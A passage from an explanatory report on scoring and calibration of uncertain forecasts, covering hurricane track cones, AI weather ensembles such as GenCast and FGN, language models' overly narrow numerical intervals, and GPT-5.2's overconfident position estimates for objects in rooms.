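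For tomorrow's temperature in one city, the ensemble members provide a set of samples that the CRPS can score in degrees. Wind is harder to score because it has two components, like a position on a map. *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (2008) addressed this problem using surface wind forecasts from a University of Washington ensemble. The results for that ensemble were mixed, but the methods matter more here. The energy score put single forecasts, ensembles and full densities on one scale, in the units of wind speed.

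The study also compared two ways to check calibration. The first is a rank histogram adapted to vectors. The second connects the ensemble members and the observed wind with the shortest possible network of lines, then measures how much the network shortens when each point is left out in turn. If leaving out the observed wind usually shortens the network the most, the observation tends to be an outlier and the ensemble is too narrow.

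### The hurricane cone

Tropical cyclone forecasts are the clearest case of a predicted position with a stated uncertainty. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts where a storm's centre will be at set times up to five days ahead. Its maps draw a cone around the storm's forecast track. According to its *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, the cone is the area swept out by a series of circles, one for each forecast time. Each circle is just large enough to contain two-thirds of the agency's forecast errors at that lead time over the previous five years. In 2026, the Atlantic circles have a radius of 46 km at 12 hours, 115 km at two days and 370 km at five days.

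When the cone first appeared in 2002, it used a cruder radius, the average error over ten years, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season*. The two-thirds rule, which gives the circles a definite probability, dates from 2007.

That probability applies to the storm's centre at one moment, so the centre should be outside any given circle a third of the time. Damaging winds and floods can reach far beyond the cone. The National Hurricane Center separately reports that the whole five-day path stays inside the cone roughly 60–70% of the time. This figure ignores most timing errors, because a storm that moves in the expected direction but much more slowly than forecast can miss every circle and still stay inside the cone.

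#### Easy and hard storms

All storms in the same ocean basin get the same circles, however predictable they are. Suppose the errors follow a round bell curve, with a standard deviation in each direction of 50 km for the half of storms that are easy to predict and 150 km for the half that are hard. A single circle would need a radius of 140 km to contain two-thirds of all positions, but it would contain 98% of the easy storms' positions and only 35% of the hard ones'. Separate radii of 74 and 222 km would give two-thirds coverage for each kind and improve the average disc score from 239 to 200 km.

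Forecasters can partly tell in advance which storms are likely to have larger track errors. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the National Hurricane Center's official review of the 2025 season, shows that track errors in the Atlantic tend to be smaller for storms that are already strong when the forecast is made. The standard circles are therefore probably too wide for major hurricanes and too narrow for weak storms, even if they cover exactly two-thirds of positions overall.

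Disagreement among models is another clue, though one storm can't show how reliable it is. Slides from NOAA, the centre's parent agency, describe the forecast for Hurricane Melissa in October 2025 as very challenging, with weak steering currents and a large spread between models. Yet the official forecast made four days before landfall in Jamaica was only 20 km off. A wide distribution would still have been reasonable, because a calibrated forecaster who is very uncertain will sometimes make a nearly perfect best guess.

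#### The 2026 experiment

In 2026 the National Hurricane Center began testing a forecast cone made of ellipses instead of circles. One axis of each ellipse allows for errors along the storm's path, when the storm moves faster or slower than forecast, and the other allows for errors to the left or right. The centre bases each axis on the 90th percentile of that kind of error over five years. It expects the storm to be inside each ellipse 90% of the time.

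If the axes are exactly those percentiles, that expectation is too high. The ellipse fits inside a band along the track that is just wide enough to contain 90% of the sideways errors, so it can't contain more than 90% of the positions. It will contain fewer if any storm is in the band but far ahead of or behind the forecast. With independent, bell-shaped errors, the ellipse would contain about 74%, and its axes would have to be 30% longer to reach 90%. The centre may have adjusted for this, since it says only that the axes are "based on" the percentiles. Counting how many past storms fell inside the ellipses would show whether they contain 90%.

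The ellipses in the new design turn with the storm's direction, but their size still comes from pooled past errors. Like the old design, they don't show whether a storm is easy or hard to forecast.

### AI ensembles

An ensemble can show that distinction because its members spread out more when the current weather makes a storm's path harder to predict. Until recently, good ensembles required running a physical simulation dozens of times on a supercomputer. Google DeepMind's GenCast was the first AI ensemble to clearly outperform ECMWF's physical one. It is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a possible weather map in repeated steps.

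*GenCast* (2023) tests cyclone forecasts by the decisions they support. The forecast probability that a storm's centre will be in a given map cell is the share of ensemble members that put it there. Suppose preparing for a storm costs $1 million and being caught unprepared costs $20 million. Preparing then lowers the expected cost whenever the probability is above 5%. "Relative economic value" measures how much such decisions save, on a scale where 0 means no better than using long-run frequencies and 1 means as good as perfect foresight.

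GenCast did significantly better than ECMWF's ensemble one day ahead across a broad range of cost–loss ratios (the cost of preparing divided by the possible loss). Up to seven days ahead, it did better when the ratio was low. These results compare each system's forecasts with storm tracks from its own reference dataset. GenCast's advantage shrank when both systems were compared with tracks from ECMWF's dataset, particularly one day ahead.

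The next systems used the CRPS for training as well as for testing. ECMWF trained AIFS-CRPS to minimise the mixture of fair and plain CRPS described earlier, and the model outperformed the centre's physics-based ensemble for most variables and forecast ranges up to about two weeks.

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's successor to GenCast, a "functional generative network" (FGN). During training, the network makes two forecasts of the same weather, and the fair CRPS scores them separately for each variable at each location. The finished system combines four independently trained networks to allow for uncertainty about the model itself. Its CRPS was better than GenCast's for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and forecast range, by 6.5% on average.

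The researchers switched back to the plain CRPS for testing because the fair score's main assumption, that the members are independent draws, did not hold. Each network supplied exactly 14 of the 56 members.

FGN's average cyclone track was about as accurate three days ahead as GenCast's was two days ahead. Part of this gain came from FGN's six-hour steps, because the software that finds storms in the forecasts works better with them than with GenCast's twelve-hour steps. A version of FGN with twelve-hour steps was still more accurate than GenCast beyond two days ahead.

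A further version was trained on storm records as well as weather maps. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the training data included nearly 5,000 storms and nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, published in *Nature*, reports that this version gained a day or more over leading operational models on storms from 2023 to 2025.

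The system produced 50 ensemble members in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. The larger ensemble is more likely to include unlikely tracks, which 50 members can easily miss.

### How good are the AI tracks?

The National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its live forecasting during the 2025 hurricane season. Cangialosi and colleagues compared the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble with the official forecasts and other models on the same set of cases. The table gives some of the mean errors, converted to kilometres. The simple baseline uses only a storm's current motion and the typical behaviour of past storms.

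| | Atlantic, 2 days | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 2 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 77 | 123 | 321 | 72 | 84 | 162 |
| Official forecast | 91 | 151 | 312 | 76 | 97 | 207 |
| ECMWF's physical model | 121 | 190 | 323 | 100 | 131 | 252 |
| Simple baseline | 354 | 544 | 794 | 276 | 428 | 748 |

The official forecasters could see the AI's predictions, so the first two rows are not independent. The 9 km gap between the AI and the official forecast at five days in the Atlantic means little because it comes from only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same few storms. The AI's lead at two and three days is more convincing because it appears in both oceans.

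Google DeepMind's lead in forecasting storm tracks also seems to have lasted. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports preliminary figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center. Up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official forecasts and those of every other publicly available model in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific.

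#### Testing the whole ensemble

These figures are all distance errors for a single track, so they don't test the ensemble's spread or show whether it has several peaks. When Typhoon Bualoi formed in 2025, the members of ECMWF's ensemble split into several clusters a few days ahead.

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, an independent test, scored the whole ensemble instead. For each forecast time, they replaced every member's storm position with a small bell curve, added the curves up to get a density, and took the log score at the storm's actual position. On 41 storms from 2025, the results were:

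| | Average log score (nats) | Storms on which it beat ECMWF's ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| FGN | 12.13 | about 90% |
| GenCast | 12.55 | 78% |
| ECMWF's physical ensemble | 13.06 | – |

FGN scored 0.93 nats better than ECMWF's ensemble, which means it typically gave the true position about 2.5 times the probability density that the ensemble did. An earlier version of GenCast, tested on 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, had a smaller advantage over ECMWF's ensemble and beat it on 68% of the storms.

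The test counts only members in which the tracking software found the storm, which was 79% of them for FGN and 66% for ECMWF's ensemble, so a member in which the storm dies out too early does not hurt the score. This is similar to the problem of refusals in geolocation. The *Nature* paper compared systems only when all of them predicted a storm, and a referee raised a related concern in its *Peer Review File* that this could favour a cautious system that misses many storms but does well on the few it predicts. The same referee asked whether the paper's energy score for tracks measured distance in degrees or along the Earth's surface, which matters for the reasons given in the section on the globe.

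AI ensembles don't always score better than physical ones. TCBench (Gomez, McGraw and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for forecasts one to five days ahead. According to Chalumeau and colleagues' summary of its results, an American physical ensemble had a better CRPS for tracks than the AI ensembles it was tested against. The two studies used different models, seasons and scoring methods, so they don't directly contradict each other.

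#### Is the spread right?

A model can score better than another without being well calibrated. Forecasters often compare an ensemble's spread with the typical error of its average, and the ratio of the two should be close to 1. FGN's ratios for ordinary weather variables were very close to 1, but Chalumeau and colleagues found calibration errors in its cyclone forecasts, and FGN underestimated the strongest winds.

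For storm tracks, *Anomalous Diffusion of Tropical Cyclones Observed in Huge Ensembles of Hindcasts* (2026) reports a spread-to-error ratio of about 0.9 for an AI ensemble with 7,424 members. If the errors followed a round bell curve, the ensemble's 90% regions would contain the storm about 85% of the time, which is mildly overconfident. For most forecast ranges, however, the data were also consistent with perfect calibration. Having so many members doesn't remove this doubt, because the number of storms available for testing stays the same.

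Training on a proper score doesn't guarantee calibration either. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) describes an AI model whose ratio was within 4% of 1 from the third day onwards, but states that calibration "is not automatic for a model trained on an ensemble score".

### Realistic storms from a location-by-location score

FGN's success with cyclones is surprising because its training score doesn't measure whether the weather in one place is consistent with the weather nearby. Each ensemble member must have low pressure and strong winds arranged around a centre over hundreds of kilometres, or there would be no cyclone track to find in it.

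As with the separate scores for latitude and longitude, the CRPS for each location can't detect a wrong relationship between locations. Suppose two neighbouring towns will either both have a storm tomorrow or both be calm. An ensemble that draws each town's weather independently scores as well as one that always gives both towns the same weather, if both ensembles have the right storm probability for each town. Alet and colleagues note that a separate model for every location could therefore score well everywhere and still miss how the weather in different places is related.

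FGN can't easily vary the weather in each town independently, because all the randomness in an ensemble member at each step comes from just 32 random numbers. The network uses these numbers everywhere on the globe to produce about 87 million output values. It also applies the same learned weights at every location, so changing one of the 32 numbers tends to affect neighbouring places with similar weather in similar ways. The easiest way to get the right spread in both towns is therefore to make them stormy in the same members.

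The score does not prevent a network from using the same random number to produce a storm in one town and calm in the other. Alet and colleagues therefore present their explanation as speculation and say that the design offers no guarantee.

The evidence that it works is fairly strong, though. The researchers averaged each forecast over areas between 120 and 3,828 km across and scored the averages, which depend on how neighbouring places vary together. FGN beat GenCast by 8.7% on these averages, even though GenCast's training targets the joint distribution. A smaller version of FGN also beat GenCast on almost every measure, without the full model's later training on forecasts up to eight steps long. In that training, each predicted map became the input for the next, which might have discouraged inconsistent maps.

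Chalumeau and colleagues checked whether the models' cyclones had stronger winds when their pressure was lower, a physical relationship that the training score does not measure. The rank correlation between pressure and wind speed was −0.83 in FGN's storms, −0.84 in GenCast's and −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses of the actual weather. FGN had learned the relationship about as well as GenCast, even though its storms were too weak.

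FGN's maps of high-altitude humidity sometimes show a faint, artificial honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal grid. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few, forcing neighbouring points to vary together when they shouldn't. A referee of the *Nature* paper doubted that scoring locations separately would produce the right large-scale patterns, and asked for direct tests of those patterns.

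### What other spatial tasks lack

Weather forecasters quickly learn how far off their predictions were. The National Hurricane Center issued 240 forecasts for Atlantic storms in 2025 and could check every predicted position within five days. But a chatbot's developer rarely learns the correct answer when someone asks where a photo was taken, and the same is true of most questions about where an object is in a room.

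Live forecasts also come before the outcome exists, so a model can't have seen the outcome in training, whereas it may have seen the location of an old photo.

The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page offers a database of individual Atlantic forecast errors going back to 1970. The centre can attach a probability to its cone only because it has these records. A geolocation service could build a similar cone by recording its errors on photos with known locations. But it would first need to decide which photos are representative, whereas the centre can use its past forecasts as the sample.

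After each storm, analysts reconstruct an agreed "best track" from all the available observations. It is deliberately smoothed, so it can differ from a hurricane's precisely known position by 10 or 15 km, but every model is scored against the same track and the same simple baseline.

Even with these advantages, cyclones provide few independent cases. The Atlantic had 13 named storms in 2025, and Chalumeau and colleagues could score only 41 storms worldwide for that year. Photos are far easier to collect, so a geolocation test using photos with known locations could check calibration on thousands of independent cases.

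## How well calibrated are language models on numerical answers?

Researchers have tested language models' uncertainty about single numbers much more thoroughly than their uncertainty about positions. The models' confidence intervals are usually too narrow. Newer models do better, but even the best of them give 90% intervals that miss the answer about 20% of the time, rather than 10%.

### How often do the intervals contain the answer?

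A Fermi question asks for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a benchmark of Fermi questions from Science Olympiad. The model answers each question with an interval whose ends are whole-number powers of ten. On 500 test questions, intervals that should have contained the answer 99% of the time did so only about 65% of the time on average.

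Rounding interval endpoints to whole powers of ten can't explain the shortfall, because the smallest rounded interval that holds at least 99% of the probability usually holds more. But the test used small models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which newer models have since replaced. The prompt also limited replies to 256 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 stronger models on 1,000 questions about numbers in the news, such as the silver supply deficit in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models could search a fixed collection of news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90% intervals contained the answer 79.1% of the time, Grok 4's 76.4%, GPT-5.4's 75.3% and DeepSeek v3.2's 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 points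 at most, so chance can't explain the shortfall from 90%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test. It covers 24 models, including Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although all three already have successors. Each model reads a report on a simulated city, strategy game or epidemic at one moment and gives quantiles for what happens later. The researchers replay the simulation 1,000 times from that moment with different random numbers, so they can compare the forecast with a distribution of outcomes.

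In the strategy game, the models' 90% intervals (from the 5% to the 95% quantile) contained only 22–77% of the outcomes. The reports left out some information, including the map, but a forecaster with less information should give wider intervals. The figures may be lower partly because the test had only eight games and most models ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

Forecasting tournaments provide little evidence about calibration on numerical answers because most of their questions for AI models are yes-or-no. Lee and colleagues cite a July 2026 report that AI models have probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on one such benchmark. A model could match them there and still give numerical intervals that are far too narrow.

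### Does asking for more confidence help?

Epstein and colleagues found that coverage hardly changed with the confidence level they requested, although a 99% interval should be much wider than a 90% one. The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini, including the interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty for misses. Scores are comparable only within a row because the penalty grows with the confidence level.

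| Level requested | Coverage, written intervals | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, written intervals | Score, token probabilities | Score, conformal adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

For the token-probability method, the researchers asked for a single whole number and read the probabilities of the 20 likeliest first tokens. They selected the most probable numbers until their combined probability reached the requested level, then used the lowest and highest as the ends of the interval. Coverage improved greatly, which suggests that the token probabilities reflected uncertainty that the written intervals left out. But at the 90% level, the score got worse. The wider intervals must have added more to the penalty than the better coverage removed, or else the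 remaining misses were larger, which is possible because the model had no chance to reason first.

Conformal adjustment did best at all three confidence levels. It widens every interval by an amount calculated from separate questions with known answers. This brought coverage close to the requested level and, averaged over three models, cut the interval score by about 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level.

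The scores also reflect how far the true answers fell outside the intervals. At the 99% level, each power of ten outside the interval adds 200 to the score. If the scores are in powers of ten, as the answers are, the 36% of true answers that fell outside GPT-4o-mini's intervals did so by about three powers of ten on average. A few extreme questions may account for much of that average, since the true answers ranged from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

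Newer models widen their intervals when asked for a higher confidence level, but not enough. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, coverage fell further short of the requested level as that level rose. Naming a level still helps. GPT-5.4's coverage was 68% when the prompt named no level and 75% when it specified 90%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 67% and 74%.

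### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" hypothesis to explain why coverage levels off. Under this hypothesis, a model could infer a distribution *F* from everything it knows, but each reply uses only a slice of *F*. The slice starts at a random point and holds a share *β* of the probability, and the model treats it as the whole distribution.

If we ask for an interval at level 1 − *α*, the model leaves out *α*/2 of the slice at each end. The interval therefore holds a share *β*(1 − *α*) of the full distribution, and if *F* is calibrated, this is also the coverage:

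coverage = *β*(1 − *α*).

As the requested level approaches 100%, coverage approaches *β* and can't go higher.

This formula fits the GPT-4o-mini results best when *β* is about 0.65. It then predicts coverage of 59%, 62% and 65% at the three levels, compared with observed figures of 63%, 59% and 64%, each with a standard error of about 2 points. The fit is tolerable, but constant coverage of about 62%, which we would expect if the requested level had no effect on the intervals, fits slightly better. Asking for 50% intervals would separate the two explanations, because the formula predicts coverage of about 33% at that level and the alternative predicts about 62%.

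One-sided errors are harder to explain with this hypothesis. The slices are equally likely to come from either side of the distribution, so a narrow tunnel should leave too many true values outside the stated range, with equal numbers above and below it. On average, the true value should exceed the model's 75% quantile with probability 0.5 − 0.25*β*, which is never more than 50%. Lee and colleagues found higher rates in both cases they examined. In the strategy game, outcomes exceeded the 75% quantile between 56% and 69% of the time, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. In forecasts of historical measles cases in US states, the figure was 82% at 20 weeks. A tunnel might still have narrowed these forecasts, but they must also have been centred too low.

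If the hypothesis is right, a simple remedy is to ask for a 90% interval many times, then take the 5% quantile of the lower ends and the 95% quantile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that under their assumptions this recovers the correct interval for any *β*, but they report no test of it. The method can work only if the replies vary a lot. With *β* at 0.65, the lower ends should be scattered between roughly the 3% and 38% quantiles of *F*. But when Gemini 2.0 Flash was asked 100 times for the coordinates of a monument in Innsbruck, it gave almost the same wrong answer each time, which left hardly any variation to use.

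Epstein and colleagues also suggest that a model becomes more confident in an answer after writing out one line of reasoning that leads to it. Qin and Andriushchenko's results don't show this effect. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, while GPT-5.1's stayed between 76% and 78%. However, more reasoning may also have made the estimates more accurate, which could hide the effect.

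### Does stated uncertainty track the actual error?

Even a model whose intervals are too narrow could be useful if it gave wider ones for harder questions. Renda and colleagues tested this with OpenEstimate, a set of 178 averages and proportions calculated from datasets on salaries, health and company finance. The models expressed their uncertainty by choosing a normal, log-normal or beta distribution and setting its parameters. (A log-normal distribution is a bell curve for the logarithm of a quantity, and a beta distribution describes a proportion between 0 and 1.)

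The table gives each model's CRPS relative to the five-record baseline described earlier, so a ratio above 1 is worse than five records.

| Model | Salaries | Health | Company finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.42 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| o3-mini | 3.17 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 1.86 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.56 | 19.17 | 2.74 |

All these models are now out of date, and the differences between columns partly reflect the baseline. Funding varies so much between companies that five records, or even 30, are probably a poor guide to the average, which makes the baseline easier to match. In the health data, o4-mini's central estimate was closer to the true value than the five-record baseline's on 74% of the questions, but its average CRPS was 17% worse, so a minority of bad forecasts must have outweighed the rest.

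In the health data, models' errors were generally smaller when they stated less uncertainty, but this pattern was not reliable for salaries or company finance. For company finance, even the best models' ranges had to extend about three stated standard deviations either side of the estimate to cover 80% of the true values, compared with 1.3 for a calibrated normal distribution. For salaries, the models were, if anything, too cautious. They tended to overestimate the true values in all three domains.

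Renda and colleagues tested o4-mini and GPT-4o with different temperatures, reasoning efforts, system prompts and ways of asking for the distribution. None of these changes made a material difference.

In QuantSightBench, all the newer models gave wider intervals, relative to the size of the answer, when their estimates were less accurate, but the adjustment was too small. Their intervals contained the answer about 86% of the time when they searched for news only once, and 65% of the time when they searched five times. The extra searches probably didn't cause the errors, because models search more when a question is hard. Since the number of searches is known before the model answers, a calibrated model would have used that number to widen its intervals until coverage was about 90% in both groups.

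Qin and Andriushchenko also report that coverage falls as the true answer gets larger, from above 80% for most models when the answer is between 1 and 10 to below 65% when it is above 100,000. This is weaker evidence of miscalibration because the groups depend on the true answer, as they do when photos are grouped by where they were taken. Grouping the questions by the model's median estimate would be a fairer test.

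### Do more capable models forecast worse?

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable language models sometimes make worse numerical forecasts. They showed models the start of a series of numbers and asked for the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles of later values. They joined the quantiles with straight lines to make a cumulative curve and calculated its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). They then compared each model's average score with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability.

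The table shows rank correlations between capability and forecast quality, along with later results from Lee and colleagues, whose team includes all three researchers. A positive number means more capable models forecast better.

| Task | Study | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial epidemics that grow, then collapse | Merrill and colleagues | −0.62 |
| Steady growth, then a similar drop | Merrill and colleagues | +0.61 |
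| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | Merrill and colleagues | +0.64 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | Merrill and colleagues | −0.41 |
| Strategy game, furthest ahead | Merrill and colleagues | −0.42 |
| Strategy game, all horizons | Lee and colleagues | +0.59 |
| Simulated epidemics | Lee and colleagues | +0.75 |
| Simulated city | Lee and colleagues | +0.82 |

Merrill and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to accelerating growth that suddenly stops. More capable models detect the growth and extend it further, which raises their upper quantiles and makes their forecasts more wrong when it ends. Claude Opus 4.6's forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but its median was about seven million times too high. The correlation was also negative for COVID-19 cases, US house prices and hyperinflation, but the researchers chose those series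 because the growth was known to have ended.

Telling the models what the numbers represented changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39 for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly.

The scoring rule affects the conclusion. On yes-or-no questions about the same strategy game, scored with the Brier score, the correlation with capability was +0.45. The Brier score is the same whether a forecast is slightly above a threshold or a million times above it, but the CRPS depends on how far off the forecast is. A few extreme forecasts can therefore dominate an average CRPS, so a negative correlation doesn't show that capable models are worse in a typical case. There is some evidence that the problem can be widespread, though. On series that collapsed, the instruction-tuned version of the largest Llama 3.1 model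 had a CRPS at least ten times worse than the untuned version's in 63% of cases.

The November results make a general decline with capability unlikely. They come from newer models. The strategy-game test also replayed each game 1,000 times instead of using a single continuation, and it divided each score by the typical spread of that quantity to limit the influence of extreme cases. Any of these changes could have reversed the correlation. In the simulated epidemics, the models also received the disease's parameters instead of an unlabelled series.

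For measles, Merrill and colleagues blame upper quantiles that are too high, but Lee and colleagues found that most outcomes were above the models' 75% quantiles. Both can be true if the forecasts were usually too low but occasionally far too high.

More capable models are also not necessarily good at forecasting. In the strategy game, no model beat a simple rule that added the average change seen in other games to the current value. The rule had an advantage, since the models saw only one game. The simulated epidemics allowed a fairer comparison, with a standard set of equations that used only the information in the report. Seven of the 24 models beat the equations.

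### What carries over to coordinates?

The same degree of overconfidence lowers coverage further on a map than on a line. Suppose a model's uncertainty is a bell curve whose stated standard deviation is too small, so that its 90% intervals for a single number contain the truth 75% of the time. The true standard deviation is then about 1.43 times the stated one. If the model is overconfident by the same factor in both directions on a map, its 90% discs will contain the true place only 68% of the time. We can't assume that models are as overconfident about places as about single numbers, but a disc whose radius looks only slightly too small may contain the true place much less often than stated.

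The effect of naming a confidence level probably carries over to positions, since nothing about it is specific to one kind of number. A prompt that asks for "an uncertainty radius" will likely get a smaller radius than one that asks for a 90% radius.

Explosive extrapolation is much less of a concern for coordinates, because the size of the Earth limits how wrong a guess can be and a photo's location isn't a quantity that grows over time. The tendency to overestimate also has no obvious counterpart, because a place further north isn't "more" than one further south. A bias towards famous or populous places seems more likely.

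Memory is harder to rule out for places than for forecasts. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of web search trends before and after June 2024, when the training data of two language models ended. Errors were about 15% larger in the later period for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 12% larger for DeepSeek-V3, but less than 2% larger for two specialised forecasting models that had not trained on the series. A cutoff date is a less reliable way to separate memory from inference in geolocation, because a street photographed after the cutoff may look the same as in older photos the model saw in training.

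These tests also show little about how well models handle distributions with several peaks, because the answer formats can hardly express them. A model could do well on all these benchmarks without having to express that a photo comes from either Québec or Scandinavia and nowhere in between.

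## How well calibrated are models when the answer is a position?

Far fewer researchers have tested models' uncertainty about positions than about single numbers. In the most direct test of a general-purpose language model, the model's stated distributions were much too narrow. Systems built to locate photos can get good log scores, but their developers have mostly tested single guesses, so we know little about whether their 90% regions contain the true place 90% of the time.

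### Finding an object from a sentence

Naveen and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, could turn a sentence into a distribution over positions in a room. They took scans of real indoor scenes and removed one object from each scene's list of contents. They then gave GPT-5.2 the rest of the list, with coordinates, and a sentence such as "There is a bag near the small table." The model had to give the centre and covariance matrix of a three-dimensional normal distribution for the missing object's position. In the main test, the researchers also told it which table the sentence referred to, so only the object's exact position was uncertain.

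The table compares GPT-5.2 with the paper's own Language Sensor Model, a small network trained on scenes like these, and with 3D-ViSTA, an existing model for 3D scenes fine-tuned on the same data. It gives each method's error and its ANEES (the average squared error relative to the stated spread), which should be 3 here.

| Method | Error, familiar scenes | Error, new scenes | ANEES, familiar scenes | ANEES, new scenes |
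|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text only | 1.78 m | 3.68 m | 72.0 | 171.9 |
| GPT-5.2, with a view from above | 2.27 m | 2.79 m | 50.1 | 79.6 |
| 3D-ViSTA, fine-tuned | 1.55 m | 3.66 m | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| Language Sensor Model | 0.71 m | 1.46 m | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The Language Sensor Model was underconfident in scenes from environments it was trained on and slightly overconfident in scenes from new environments. GPT-5.2 had no such training, but its text-only errors also doubled in the new scenes, so those scenes were probably harder as well as unfamiliar.

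We can work out how much uncertainty each model stated, because for a bell curve in three dimensions

average log score = average of log(*σ*₁*σ*₂*σ*₃) + ½ ANEES + 1.5 log 2π,

where *σ*₁, *σ*₂ and *σ*₃ are the stated standard deviations along the curve's three axes. With text only, GPT-5.2's log scores of 35.8 and 86.0 nats imply a typical standard deviation of about 38 cm in familiar scenes and 41 cm in new ones. It therefore stated almost the same uncertainty in both, although its errors were twice as large in the new scenes. The Language Sensor Model's typical standard deviation rose from about 40 cm to 91 cm, roughly in line with its errors.

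The prompt may have contributed to GPT-5.2's overconfidence. It suggested a spread of 0.05–0.2 metres for relations such as "on" and 0.5–2 metres for vaguer ones such as "near". But an object that is equally likely to be anywhere along a 1.5-metre table has a standard deviation of 0.43 metres along the table's length. The prompt also gave these spreads in metres but asked for a covariance matrix, whose entries are in square metres.

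#### A few enormous misses

A few extreme misses dominated GPT-5.2's ANEES of 72. The researchers' software set a minimum standard deviation of 10 cm in every direction. If a model stated that minimum and was wrong by 5 metres, the normalised squared error would be 2,500, enough to raise the average over all 2,058 sentences by more than 1. Chance can't explain the overall result, though, because the standard error of the average is only about 15.

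The researchers then tried to correct GPT-5.2's distributions in three ways. The first multiplied every covariance matrix by the same number, which they fitted on separate data. The second used a different factor for each axis. The third put measured spreads for each spatial relation into the prompt as examples.

| Correction to GPT-5.2, text only | ANEES, familiar scenes | ANEES, new scenes |
|---|---|---|
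| None | 72.0 | 171.9 |
| One factor for everything | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| One factor for each axis | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| Measured spreads in the prompt | 10.9 | 42.3 |

The single factor was about 17, which made every standard deviation about four times as large. Rescaling brought the average much closer to 3 but did not move the centres of the distributions, so the errors were still 2.5 times the Language Sensor Model's.

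The rescaling also made typical answers too cautious. In another test, with sentences of varying ambiguity, the rescaled distributions had values of only 0.1 to 0.6. These appear to be medians, and the median for a calibrated distribution is about 2.4. Undoing the rescaling suggests that GPT-5.2's typical value was at most about 10. The model was therefore moderately overconfident in most cases and severely overconfident in a few, and no single scaling factor can correct both.

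#### Leaving out the right table

When a sentence fits several objects, a model must also work out which ones the speaker might mean. Naveen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 list the candidates. When it could name only one object, it chose the right one 54% of the time. With five candidates, its list included the right object 79% of the time, compared with 80% when it chose how many to list.

In about a fifth of cases, the distribution has no peak at the right object, no matter how carefully the system sets the widths of the other peaks. The Language Sensor Model has the same problem when it isn't told which object the sentence means, because it then relies on GPT-5.2's list.

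GPT-5.2 was better calibrated on ambiguous sentences when it first listed the candidates and then gave a bell curve for each than when it wrote the whole mixture in one reply.

### A robot that trusts the sentence

A robot can combine a sentence with what its camera sees by multiplying the probabilities from each, which makes overconfidence dangerous. If the bell curve from the sentence has a standard deviation of 38 cm and the object is 3 metres from its centre, the density at the object is more than 30 trillion times lower than at the centre, a difference that ordinary camera evidence can hardly outweigh.

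Naveen and colleagues tested this on 54 recorded runs through indoor scenes. Every method used the same route and camera images, so the methods differed only in the distribution they produced from the sentence. The table shows the average information gain, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability a method gave the object's true position to the probability under a uniform distribution over the mapped space. A negative value means the method did worse than the uniform distribution.

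| Sources of information | Gain, object seen (44 runs) | Gain, object never seen (10 runs) | Distance from likeliest spot to object, object seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | −0.60 nats | −5.20 nats | 5.52 m |
| Camera and GPT-5.2, whole mixture at once | −6.22 nats | −1.15 nats | 2.35 m |
| Camera and GPT-5.2, one candidate at a time | −1.85 nats | −2.93 nats | 2.25 m |
| Camera and GPT-5.2, view from above | −2.26 nats | −4.89 nats | 2.45 m |
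| Camera and Language Sensor Model | +3.77 nats | +1.65 nats | 1.41 m |

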